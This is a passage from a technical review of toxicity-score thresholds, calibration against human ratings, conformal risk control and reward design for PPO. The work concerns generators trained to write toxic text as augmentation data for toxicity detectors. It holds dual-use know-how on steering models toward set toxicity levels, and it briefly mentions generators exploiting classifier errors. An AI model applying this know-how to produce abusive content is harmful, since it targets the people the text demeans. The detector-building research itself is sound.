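### Where 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 come from

Evaluations with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models, conventionally use a cut-off of 0.5. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, Perspective scores them, and the evaluators count the openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

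If the score were an accurate probability, 0.5 would be the point at which "toxic" becomes the likelier label, and cutting there would produce the fewest wrong labels overall. That is only the right aim if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let *a* be the cost of keeping a nontoxic text under the label "toxic" and *b* the cost of throwing away a toxic one. Keeping a text with probability *p* of being toxic is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, that is, when

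$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold should be 0.5 if a mislabelled text does as much harm as a lost one, 0.7 if it does 7/3 times as much, and 0.3 if it does 3/7 as much. In data augmentation, a lost text does very little harm because the generator can write another, while a mislabelled text trains the detector on a false label. So if the score could be taken at face value, the acceptance threshold should normally be above 0.5.

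Bodaghi and colleagues give two reasons for their training threshold of 0.7. First, they tried several values while tuning the training settings, and 0.7 or higher gave "the most satisfactory results", although they don't explain what they counted as satisfactory. Second, they considered 0.5 but rejected it because 0.7 would admit only text with "a higher degree of toxicity". This conflicts with their own description of the score as a probability that does not measure severity. They could more defensibly have said that texts scoring above 0.7 are more likely to be toxic. Other researchers also commonly use 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues give it as their example of the ad hoc thresholds that researchers use to turn Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels, often without reporting the threshold.

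Bodaghi and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 0.3 after reading generated texts and finding that those below 0.3 were typically nontoxic and those above it "potentially toxic". They don't report how many texts were read or how many people read them. Inspecting the texts was sensible, but "potentially toxic" is a weak basis for labeling every accepted text in the dataset "toxic".

### Why train to a stricter threshold

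There is a good case for setting the training threshold above the acceptance threshold, to allow for variation in a generator's scores from one text to the next. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure) and the acceptance threshold is 0.3, only about 2% of texts fall below it when training raises the average score to 0.7, compared with about 40% when training stops raising the average at 0.35. The gap also protects against errors in the scorer, since a text that scores 0.75 would probably still pass if another classifier rated it somewhat lower.

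The stricter threshold has drawbacks. Fewer of the generator's early texts reach it, so the generator has fewer successes to learn from. Reaching it can also require the generator to move further from the reference model. And because the score measures how unmistakable the toxicity is, a high threshold favours open abuse over veiled hostility, although detectors probably need more examples of veiled hostility.

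The gap also meant that in AugmenToxic, a text scoring 0.5 counted as a failure during training but then entered the dataset as toxic. The texts scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 are therefore failed attempts at higher scores, not a deliberate sample of milder toxicity.

### Checking a threshold against human ratings

Perspective's score is not an accurate probability for most collections of text. Jigsaw normalised it on data that was half toxic and half nontoxic, as Hartmann and colleagues report, and hardly any real collection looks like that. If the score *s* were exactly right for such a balanced set, Bayes' rule would give the probability in a collection where a share π of the texts is toxic:

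$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

Among ordinary comments, of which 10% are toxic, a score of 0.7 then corresponds to a 21% probability that the comment is toxic. Among paraphrases of toxic comments, of which a hypothetical 75% are still toxic, the same score corresponds to 88%, and even a score of 0.3 corresponds to 56%. This may be part of why 0.3 looked acceptable to Bodaghi and colleagues when they read their texts. The formula assumes that both collections contain the same kind of toxic texts and the same kind of nontoxic texts. Generated text may well break that assumption, so although the formula gives a reason to check a threshold, it cannot replace the check.

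The rater study by Goyal and colleagues allows a rough test of Perspective's scores on real comments. To limit the abuse their raters had to read, they drew 30% of the sample from comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 and the rest from below. If those scores were accurate, more than half of the comments above 0.6, and so more than 15% of the whole sample, should have received average ratings on the toxic side of the scale. The highest share in their tables is 7.2%, for the control group's ratings of comments on which it differed strongly from the African American group. Where the two groups differed little, the share was 2.3%. Perspective evidently overestimated the toxicity of many of these comments, perhaps because so many mentioned identities, which is known to cause false alarms.

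The remedy is calibration, which means measuring how often people agree with the classifier at each score level. In the invented example below, a generator has written 1,000 texts that score 0.3 or above, and people have judged all of them.

| Score | Texts | Judged toxic | Texts kept with the floor at the bottom of this row | Share of kept texts judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 400 | 35% | 1,000 | 58.5% |
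| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 60% | 600 | 74% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 85% | 300 | 88% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 95% | 100 | 95% |

A floor of 0.3 keeps all 1,000 texts, but raters judged 415 of them nontoxic. A floor of 0.7 keeps 300 texts with only 35 wrong labels, but loses 320 of the 585 toxic texts. The earlier rule for weighing these two errors now applies to the human percentages instead of the raw scores. The lowest row of scores, where 35% of texts are toxic, is worth keeping only if losing a toxic text is at least 1.9 times as bad as mislabelling a nontoxic one. If the two errors are equally bad, the best of these floors is 0.5, and if mislabelling is three times as bad, it is 0.7.

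A project can rate a sample instead of every text, for example by drawing 50 texts at random from each row and having several people judge each one. The estimate of 88% for the floor of 0.7 would then have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 82% or 94%. That is precise enough to choose between floors of 0.3 and 0.7, but not between 0.70 and 0.75. The raters should not see the scores, which would influence their judgments.

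The ratings must also come from text the generator writes after training. Reinforcement learning changes what the generator writes and may lead it to produce texts that the classifier scores wrongly, so percentages measured before or during training can be too favourable.

### A guarantee from conformal risk control

A floor chosen from a sample can look better than it is by luck. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that allows for this and guarantees a limit on the average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the rule. A project decides on the highest average loss α it will tolerate, has people rate *n* texts, and computes the average loss R̂(λ) on those texts for every candidate floor λ. It then takes the lowest floor for which

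$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

where *B* is the largest loss a single text can cause. The second term treats the next, unrated text as though it will cause the largest possible loss. Under the method's assumptions, the expected loss on that next text is then at most α, whatever the quality of the classifier. A bad classifier only forces the floor up and leaves fewer texts.

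For an acceptance floor, a text's loss is 1 if the floor lets it through and people judge it nontoxic, and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1. With the 1,000 rated texts above and α at 5%, the floor of 0.5 fails because (155 + 1)/1,001 is 15.6%, and the floor of 0.7 passes because (35 + 1)/1,001 is 3.6%.

This guarantee limits mislabelled texts to 5% of all the texts that go into the filter. Their share of the texts kept can be higher, and here it is 11.7% (35 of 300). Somebody building a dataset cares about this second share, which the original method can't control.

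The method needs a loss that never rises when the floor rises, and the share of nontoxic texts among those that pass does not always meet this requirement. A higher floor cannot increase the number of nontoxic texts that pass, but it can increase their share if the classifier gives some of its highest scores to nontoxic texts, such as harmless ones that name a minority. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses like this the original rule can fail by almost any amount.

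Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to the error rate among kept items. The project takes the lowest floor at which the error rate among the kept, rated texts is at most α. The guarantee is then weaker by an amount that depends on the stability of the choice:

$$\text{error rate among kept texts} \leq \alpha + \frac{\varepsilon}{q}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

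Here *q* is the share of texts kept. *K* is the largest number of places the floor moves in the score ranking when any one rated text is left out, and *E*[*K*] is its expected value, which a project can estimate by resampling its ratings. The paper's printed bound adds ε without dividing it by *q*, but the division follows from how the paper defines the loss. If α is 12% and 30% of 1,000 rated texts are kept, an invented *E*[*K*] of 5 gives an ε of about 0.9% and a guaranteed limit of about 15%. A classifier that ranks texts well gives a small *K*, because the error rate then crosses the target at one clear point.

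A project with only a few candidate floors can instead use the guarantees that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives for choosing from a fixed list of settings. These guarantees work well as long as the rated sample is large relative to the list.

All these methods assume that the rated texts and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, the same generator must write both from the same mix of prompts, the same kind of raters must judge both, and the scorer must stay the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the condition that any trained model that enters the loss stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so a guarantee computed halfway through training no longer holds at the end.

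The guarantee also holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the next text and the random draw of the rated sample, so an unlucky sample can produce a floor that is too low. One of the original experiments, on finding polyps in medical images, had a target error of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the measured error averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. A project that builds only one dataset should therefore leave a margin below its target error.

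*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests a related method, which calibrates a machine's toxicity score against a human one to limit a chatbot's worst responses. The experiments used no human raters. Scores from the open-source classifier Detoxify stood in for the human scores, and a copy of Detoxify retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. This tests the mathematics under controlled disagreement between the two scores, but it leaves out the disagreement among real raters.

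### When the scorer changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, so the meaning of a fixed threshold could change suddenly. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic and 232 from nontoxic to toxic, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

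The change can also distort comparisons between methods. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used the late-2023 version of Perspective to score the output of Quark, a detoxified model. Quark's average maximum toxicity was 0.148, compared with 0.196 in the original publication, and 1.8% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation, compared with 3.5%. But they took their PPO figure, 0.218, from earlier work and compared it with 0.082 for their own method, which gives their headline reduction of 62%. If PPO's score had fallen in the same proportion as Quark's, the reduction would be about 50%.

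If the toxicity scorer is updated during training, the reward changes and training starts optimizing the generator for a different target. An update between two batches of output changes the pass rate even though the generator is the same.

Perspective API is due to close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to archive their scores before then, along with the date of each query and the thresholds used. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but recommend using them only for comparison with older work. For new projects, they recommend human labels where possible and otherwise open-weight classifiers, whose version stays fixed because users can keep the files.

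None of the replacements examined is fully satisfactory. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and according to its documentation it treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI can change its moderation service while keeping the same "latest" label, which would recreate the problem of silent updates. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harmful text from a written prompt, so changing the prompt changes what the threshold means.

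Copying the number 0.7 to any of these classifiers would be a mistake, because their scores are on different scales. A fixed set of human-rated texts makes it possible to carry over what the old threshold achieved. The project scores the set with both classifiers, notes what share of the texts above the old floor people judged toxic, and looks for the floor on the new classifier that gives the same share. In the invented example, the old floor of 0.7 kept 300 texts, 88% of them toxic. Suppose a new classifier gives these results on the same 1,000 texts:

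| Floor on the new classifier | Texts kept | Judged toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 430 | 335 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 310 | 273 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 190 | 175 | 92% |

The equivalent floor is 0.6. Keeping 0.7 would have cut the yield by more than a third.

Picking the new floor that keeps the same number of texts would save the cost of human ratings, but it would preserve only the pass rate. If the new classifier ranks texts less accurately, the share of mislabelled texts would rise unnoticed. Even when ratings show that two floors give the same overall share of mislabelled texts, the floors can admit different texts. It therefore helps to check separately how each classifier treats veiled hostility, harmless mentions of minorities, and texts longer than 501 characters, since Perspective scored only the first 501.

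The rated set should also include texts that the old classifier scored below its floor. The 1,000 texts in the example all scored at least 0.3, so they would not include the coded slur, which scored 0.15, and testing on them would not show whether a new classifier recognised it. Neither the generator nor the new classifier must be trained on the rated set. Once the project trains its generator against the new classifier, it needs ratings of a new sample of texts, because the old set no longer represents what the generator writes.

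## How a score or a human rating becomes a reward

Training needs a numerical reward for every text the generator writes, and the same floor or band can be turned into several different rewards. The choice affects whether texts overshoot the limit, whether training gets going at all, and how strongly the reward competes with the KL penalty. Human ratings are harder to use because people usually give them as comparisons, which show that one text is more toxic than another but not whether either is toxic enough.

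### Four reward shapes

Suppose a project wants texts that score between 0.5 and 0.7. It could reward the raw toxicity score, put a step at the floor of 0.5, put a step at both ends of the band, or use the negative distance from a target of 0.6. Three texts would then earn these rewards:

| Toxicity score | Raw score | Step at the floor | Step at both ends of the band | Negative distance to the target |
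|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −1 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | +1 | +1 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | +1 | −1 | −0.35 |

With the raw score, the text at 0.95 gets the highest reward, so training keeps pushing toxicity past the band. The step at the floor gives 0.55 and 0.95 the same reward. It neither rewards nor penalizes the extra toxicity, but a generator whose scores vary from text to text will fall below the floor less often if its average is well above it. Only the band step and the distance reward discourage overshooting.

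Step rewards, however, teach PPO nothing when almost no text passes. Suppose, for illustration, that one text in a thousand passes and a batch holds 64 texts. About 94% of batches then contain no passing text. Every text in such a batch earns −1, so none earns more than expected and the update has nothing to reinforce. The distance reward still ranks a text at 0.3 above one at 0.2, so training can move towards the band even from far away.

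Near the edge of the band, the band step has the advantage instead. Moving a text's score from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the reward by 2 points under the band step but by only 0.1 under the distance reward, and that smaller gain may not outweigh the KL penalty.

Researchers who control the length of texts have combined the two. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists rewards for "more than", "less than", "equal to" and "between". For "between", the reward is zero inside the range and falls by one for every unit of length outside it. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) has a similar reward for long documents, with a plateau of 1 inside the range and a slope on each side. Carried over to a toxicity band of 0.5 to 0.7, the same formula would be

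$$r(s) = \begin{cases} s/0.5 & \text{if } s < 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.5 \leq s \leq 0.7 \\ (1-s)/0.3 & \text{if } s > 0.7 \end{cases}$$

The three texts in the table would earn 0.4, 1 and about 0.17. This reward is probably the best default for a band, since it gives a signal at every score and doesn't favour one part of the band over another. The analogy with length is limited because a program can count words exactly, whereas a toxicity score is an estimate, and a text can fall in the band because the classifier has misjudged it.

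The reward can also peak smoothly at the target. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023) used PPO with a bell-shaped reward, which is 1 when a summary has exactly the requested readability and drops steeply on both sides. If the target were a toxicity of 0.6 and the bell had a standard deviation of 0.1, a text at 0.2 would earn 0.0003 and one at 0.3 would earn 0.011. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 would barely raise the reward, so a narrow bell has the same problem as a step. A project could start with a wide bell and narrow it as the scores approach the target.

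### What the KL penalty does to a reward

How far a reward should move the generator depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty, and the ideal outcome has an exact formula. For a given prompt, let *p*₀(*y*) be the reference model's probability of writing text *y*, *p*(*y*) the generator's, and *r*(*y*) the reward. KL-penalised training tries to maximise

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

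Now define a new distribution by multiplying every reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and dividing by the total *Z*, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(*p*\*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

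$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of *p* from *p*\*. It is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the best possible generator. A text's new probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

For a step reward, let Δ be the gap between the reward for passing and the reward for failing, *P*₀ the reference model's pass rate and *P* the ideal generator's. All passing texts get the same multiplier and all failing texts get another, so

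$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The odds of passing are multiplied by exp(Δ/β), while the passing texts keep their probabilities relative to one another. As Δ/β grows, the ideal generator approaches the reference model with its failing texts removed. Rejection sampling produces this same limiting distribution, but discards the failed drafts. A reward that is a step at a floor gives a text scoring 0.99 no advantage over one scoring 0.71. Real training may still collapse onto a few high-scoring texts, but this objective doesn't require it.

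With the raw score as the reward and β at 0.1, by contrast, a text scoring 0.95 gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over one scoring 0.55. This alone makes the raw score a poor choice for a project that wants only a minimum level of toxicity.

### The +1 and −10 in AugmenToxic

We can use the formula to check an unusual choice in AugmenToxic, which gave a paraphrase a reward of +1 if its Perspective score was 0.7 or above and −10 if it was lower. Bodaghi and colleagues argued that rewards of +1 and −1 might lead the generator to learn to write only nontoxic text, because a penalty of 1 would not separate success from failure clearly enough.

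In the ideal objective, raising the penalty from −1 to −10 has the same effect as using a smaller β. The asymmetric reward (+1 or −10) equals the symmetric reward (+1 or −1) multiplied by 5.5, minus 4.5. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Multiplying the reward by 5.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5.5, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty.

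How much this matters depends on β, which the study does not report. The values of β and the starting pass rates below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them with the formula.

| Starting pass rate | β | Ideal pass rate with +1 and −1 | Ideal pass rate with +1 and −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 40% | 98% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.7% | 71% |
| 20% | 0.2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
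| 1% | 0.2 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

In the first row, the symmetric reward has a gap of 2, which multiplies the odds by e, from 0.25 to 0.68. The asymmetric reward has a gap of 11, which multiplies the odds by e⁵·⁵, or about 245. With a weak KL penalty, almost every text passes under either reward, so the −10 is unnecessary.

The authors' fear is therefore wrong as stated, but it points to a real problem. Under the symmetric reward, a generator that wrote only nontoxic text would always earn −1, the lowest possible reward, so this reward could not favour that outcome. But if β is large and few texts pass at the start, a gap of 2 may be too small to move the generator away from its mostly nontoxic starting point, as in the second row.

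The formula applies to each prompt separately. If half the prompts start at a pass rate of 40% and the other half at zero, the average is again 20%, but with +1, −10 and a β of 2, the ideal average is about 50% instead of 98%. Raising the penalty cannot help on prompts where the reference model never writes a passing text. This is a practical concern when the prompts are neutral encyclopedia sentences, as they apparently were in AugmenToxic.

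Real PPO may depart from the ideal in either direction. It subtracts an expected reward that a second network has to learn. With rewards of +1 and −10 and a pass rate of 20%, the average reward is −7.8, so a well-trained network would give passing texts an advantage of +8.8 and failing texts −2.2. An untrained network that predicts zero would give them +1 and −10. Early updates would then mostly push the generator away from its failures, with little indication of what to write instead. AugmenToxic ran for at most 20 PPO steps, so the second network may never have learned to predict the average reward accurately. If so, the unequal rewards could have made learning noisier.

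Normalisation can instead cancel a change in the reward for failing. Many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. At a pass rate of 20%, and ignoring the KL penalty, passing then gives +2 and failing gives −0.5, whether the original reward for failing was −1 or −10. *LongWriter-Zero* normalised the advantages for length, writing quality and format separately before averaging them, so that no component could dominate because of its numerical scale. If a toxicity reward were normalised separately in this way, replacing −1 with −10 would have no effect.

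Some PPO software also adjusts β during training to keep the generator at a set distance from the reference model. A larger reward would push the generator further away, so β would rise and cancel part of the intended effect. Without knowing β, or whether it was fixed, readers can't tell from the publication what the −10 contributed. A test with +1 and −1 at several values of β would have shown this with little effort.

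### Rewards learned from people's choices

A further problem is that the scores from a reward model trained on human judgements may have no natural zero, because people usually judge texts by comparison. The labellers employed by Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four continuations, and Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers compare every pair among four answers to each question. The reward model is then trained to give scores that would explain these choices.

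The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. If texts A and B have rewards *R*_A and *R*_B, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If two texts have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If their rewards differ by 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-reward text is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

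Asking raters which of two texts is more toxic ranks the texts but doesn't set a threshold, because the formula uses only the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are 1 and 2, adding 100 to both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Raters would also give the same answer for two polite remarks, one slightly curt, as for two vicious remarks, one slightly worse. A reward floor at zero or any other number would therefore be arbitrary.

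The problem is worse when only answers to the same prompt are compared, because the reward model can then add a different constant for each prompt without changing any of its predictions. A reward of 2 for one prompt may therefore not mean the same as a reward of 2 for another. This is harmless if the goal is only to increase toxicity, since the constant cancels in the ideal KL-penalised result. But a toxicity floor or band won't work unless something fixes the reward scale.

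The difference between two texts' rewards shows how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much they differ in severity. If every rater agrees that a mild insult is more toxic than a neutral remark, training can push their rewards far apart, even though the insult is mild.

Absolute ratings show how toxic people consider a text with a given reward. A project could take a few hundred texts for different prompts, ask several people whether each is toxic, and record how their answers change with the learned reward. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of raters call texts with a reward of about −1 toxic, 50% do so at 0.5 and 80% at 2. Half the raters would then call a text at a floor of 0.5 toxic, and 80% would at a floor of 2. The comparisons used to learn the reward should also include pairs of texts from different prompts, so that rewards are comparable across prompts.

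Another option is to train the reward model on graded ratings from the start. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses datasets that rate each answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and complexity. On such a scale, "complexity 2" is a meaningful target, and the negative distance to 2 can serve as a reward. A toxicity project would need clear descriptions of each grade, because raters differ in how readily they give the highest grades.

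In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested whether models could follow ten requested levels of a quality, from 0 to 9. Because no standard exists for measuring the absolute intensity of a text, they compared texts with each other and computed Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rest on essentially the same formula as Bradley–Terry. This is a sensible way to check that level 7 comes out stronger than level 4, but someone still has to decide the lowest level that counts as toxic in the training data.

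### Rewards for sentences and single words

All the rewards so far arrive once, at the end of a text. If a long text scores 0.9, PPO needs many examples to learn which part was responsible. Two groups that wanted to lower toxicity gave the reward in smaller pieces. Both used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so only the comparison within each study is still informative.

Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu and colleagues) uses Perspective to score the text after every sentence. Each sentence's reward is the score before it minus the score after it, so a sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward. These rewards add up to the score at the start minus the score at the end. Apart from a constant, this total equals a single reward for the whole text, but it is spread across the sentences instead of given at the end.

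Rewarding each sentence instead of the whole text reduced toxicity further. The researchers generated four continuations for each prompt and took the highest toxicity score among them. The average was 0.192 for unmodified GPT-2, 0.130 after PPO with one reward for the whole text, and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. Perplexity, a rough test of fluency that measures how surprising another language model finds the text, was 9.77 with sentence rewards and 11.75 without them. Sentence rewards also made toxicity fall faster during training, but they required more calls to the classifier. Because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity scores, we can't tell from this experiment whether the generator had learned to exploit Perspective's errors.

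The same idea would suit a band, although the study did not try it. The reward for a sentence would be how much it reduces the distance to the target. For example, with a target of 0.6, hypothetical scores might be 0.1 at the start and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after each of three sentences. The rewards would be +0.2, +0.3 and −0.3, so PPO could penalize the third sentence for overshooting the target.

*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces TOLE, a method that rewards each token separately. After each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the text has the wanted property, and the reward depends on how much the token changed that estimate. To keep the generator from learning the classifier's exact scoring patterns, TOLE sorts the rewards into a few intervals and adds random noise within each one. A large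 improvement still gets a higher reward than a small one, but differences between similar rewards disappear.

In this study, the highest score among 25 continuations averaged 0.206 for TOLE, 0.237 for Quark (a method that attaches reward levels to the prompt) and 0.288 for PPO. TOLE also had the lowest perplexity of the three, at 15.45, but slightly less variety in its wording. These margins deserve some caution because Quark's developers had reported 0.196 for Quark and 0.218 for PPO on the same kind of test, which would put Quark ahead of TOLE. Perspective may have changed between the two studies, and the training set-ups also differed. Li and colleagues trained their own classifier for the reward and used Perspective only for the final test, which makes their test stricter than one where Perspective supplies both the reward and the final score.

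Using token rewards to raise toxicity would probably have the side effect of favoring swear words and slurs, because these tokens are likely to cause the largest jumps in a classifier's estimate. A hostile remark built up over a whole sentence would receive little reward at any single token.

### Asking for a level

A reward with a fixed toxicity band trains a generator for that band only, so getting milder text later requires training again. Conditioning avoids this by putting a label for the reward level in front of the prompt during training. After training, a user can in principle request a level by choosing its label.

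Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2 in this way. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. The generator writes texts, and Perspective scores them.
2. The algorithm sorts all texts collected so far by reward and divides them into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own special token.
3. The generator learns to imitate the texts in each group when it sees that group's token, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original model.

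Quark always generates new texts, including those in the final test, from the token for the highest reward, which here meant the lowest toxicity. Unmodified GPT-2's highest toxicity score among 25 continuations averaged 0.527. Quark and PPO both cut this by more than half, with Quark slightly ahead. Human raters didn't confirm that lead on prompts like those used in training, where they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. The paper's summary claims an advantage over every baseline here, but its table doesn't support that. The raters did find Quark's text more fluent than PPO's in 28% of comparisons and less fluent in 18%.

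Quark's tokens are of limited use for requesting a particular toxicity level because they stand for ranks within the collected texts, not fixed scores. In the first round, the token for the middle fifth might cover toxicity scores from 0.2 to 0.35. After the generator adds milder texts, the same token might cover scores from 0.05 to 0.1 (all figures are invented).

ALT, Abadal Lloret and colleagues' method, replaced the tokens with the phrases "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". A language model has already learned something about what these words mean, which may explain why ALT outperformed Quark even when the same version of Perspective scored both. But ALT also assigned its phrases by rank, so "medium toxic" meant the middle fifth of the texts in the pool, whether or not a reader would have described them that way. The researchers again tested only the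 "nontoxic" label and left the use of several labels to future work.

A separate experiment in the same study used labels that were closer to fixed levels. GPT-3.5 gave each chatbot answer whichever of four descriptions best matched its meaning, from "harmless and very helpful" to "harmful". After training, the share of answers in the best category rose by 49% and the share of harmful ones fell by 50%. This shows that labels based on content can work as well as ranks, at least when the aim is the top category.

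Quark or ALT would need three changes to generate text at several toxicity levels. The labels should stand for fixed ranges of a score or of human ratings, such as 0.5 to 0.7. The model should generate new training texts under every label, not only the most desirable one. The final test should measure, for each label, how many of the texts requested at that level fall within its range.

### Requested intermediate levels since 2025

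More recent studies have tested intermediate levels, but mostly for qualities other than toxicity and mostly without training the generator by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Steering*, a benchmark for qualities such as humour and persuasiveness, notes that earlier methods seldom let a user set a quality on a continuous scale.

Zhang and colleagues state the problem most clearly. They contrast maximising a reward with reaching a target, and they minimise the squared distance to the target. Their method doesn't change the model's weights. Instead, a small network learns to predict the final rating from the model's internal state partway through a text. If the prediction is above or below the target, the system adjusts that state to bring the prediction closer. On two models of around three to four billion parameters, this method hit the requested combination of five ratings more often than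 the methods they compared it with, which included stating the desired ratings in the prompt. The ratings covered qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity but not toxicity, which may behave differently because a single word can change a toxicity score a lot.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses a classifier that separates toxic from nontoxic text to steer a model's choice of words towards one or the other, but not towards a level of toxicity in between. The method raised toxicity considerably more than picking the best of several drafts did.

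Trusca and Allein (2025), in *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding*, aimed for set toxicity levels so that a model would restate Reddit sentences with the range of toxicity that human readers give them. Their method gives toxic words a bonus while the text scores below the requested level and a deduction once it scores above. In one example, a sentence scoring 0.47 with a requested level of 0.2 produced restatements scoring 0.17 and 0.21.

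The published settings make it doubtful that the method was responsible for this apparently close control. The full version divides the bonus by 100 times the requested score, so at a score of 0.2 it can change a word's unnormalised probability by at most about 5%, and at higher scores by less. The broader results are also weak. The correlation between the toxicity of generated and human-written restatements rose from 0.41 to 0.43 for the largest model, from 0.38 to 0.44 for the second largest and from 0.43 to 0.46 for the smallest, while the reported standard deviations over three runs were between 0.32 and 0.56. Trusca and Allein did not report how often the generated text met the requested level.

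None of these studies used reinforcement learning to train a generator for an intermediate level of toxicity. The case for a band or distance reward rests on the formula for the ideal result and on experiments with length and readability, which a program can measure directly. A project that uses such a reward should compare it with rejection sampling from the reference model at the same band, and have people rate the texts that fall within it.

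## A threshold on each text, on the average, or on the whole distribution

A project can require every text to score between 0.4 and 0.6, the scores to average 0.5, or the scores to follow a chosen distribution, such as a third low, a third medium and a third high. Each requirement needs a different reward. For example, a generator's texts can average exactly 0.5 even when few or none of them score between 0.4 and 0.6.

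### The same average, three different datasets

Suppose a reference model writes texts that score 0.1 with probability 0.7, 0.5 with probability 0.2, and 0.9 with probability 0.1. Its mean score is 0.26, and 20% of its texts fall in the band from 0.4 to 0.6.

The smallest change that moves the mean to 0.5, measured by KL divergence from the reference model, multiplies each text's probability by exp(η*s*), where *s* is its score and η is a number to be found. This is the ideal result of rewarding the raw score. A mean of 0.5 lies halfway between 0.1 and 0.9, so the low and high texts must end up equally likely:

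$$0.7\,e^{0.1\eta} = 0.1\,e^{0.9\eta}, \qquad e^{0.8\eta} = 7, \qquad \eta \approx 2.43$$

The table compares this result with the two other requirements. The last row gives the divergence from the reference model in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Score | Reference model | Mean moved to 0.5 | Every text in the band | A third at each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 36% | 0% | 33% |
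| 0.5 | 20% | 27% | 100% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 36% | 0% | 33% |
| Mean score | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.32 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

Moving the mean to 0.5 raises the share of texts in the band only from 20% to 27%. Most of the added probability goes to texts scoring 0.9, because they raise the average fastest. A generator that wrote half its texts at 0.1 and half at 0.9 would also average 0.5, with no texts in the band.

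Training data for a toxicity detector needs a limit on each text, because each text gets its own label. For a simulated discussion, a target for the whole distribution of toxicity works better. Probably few projects need only a particular average.

### Khalifa's distributional approach

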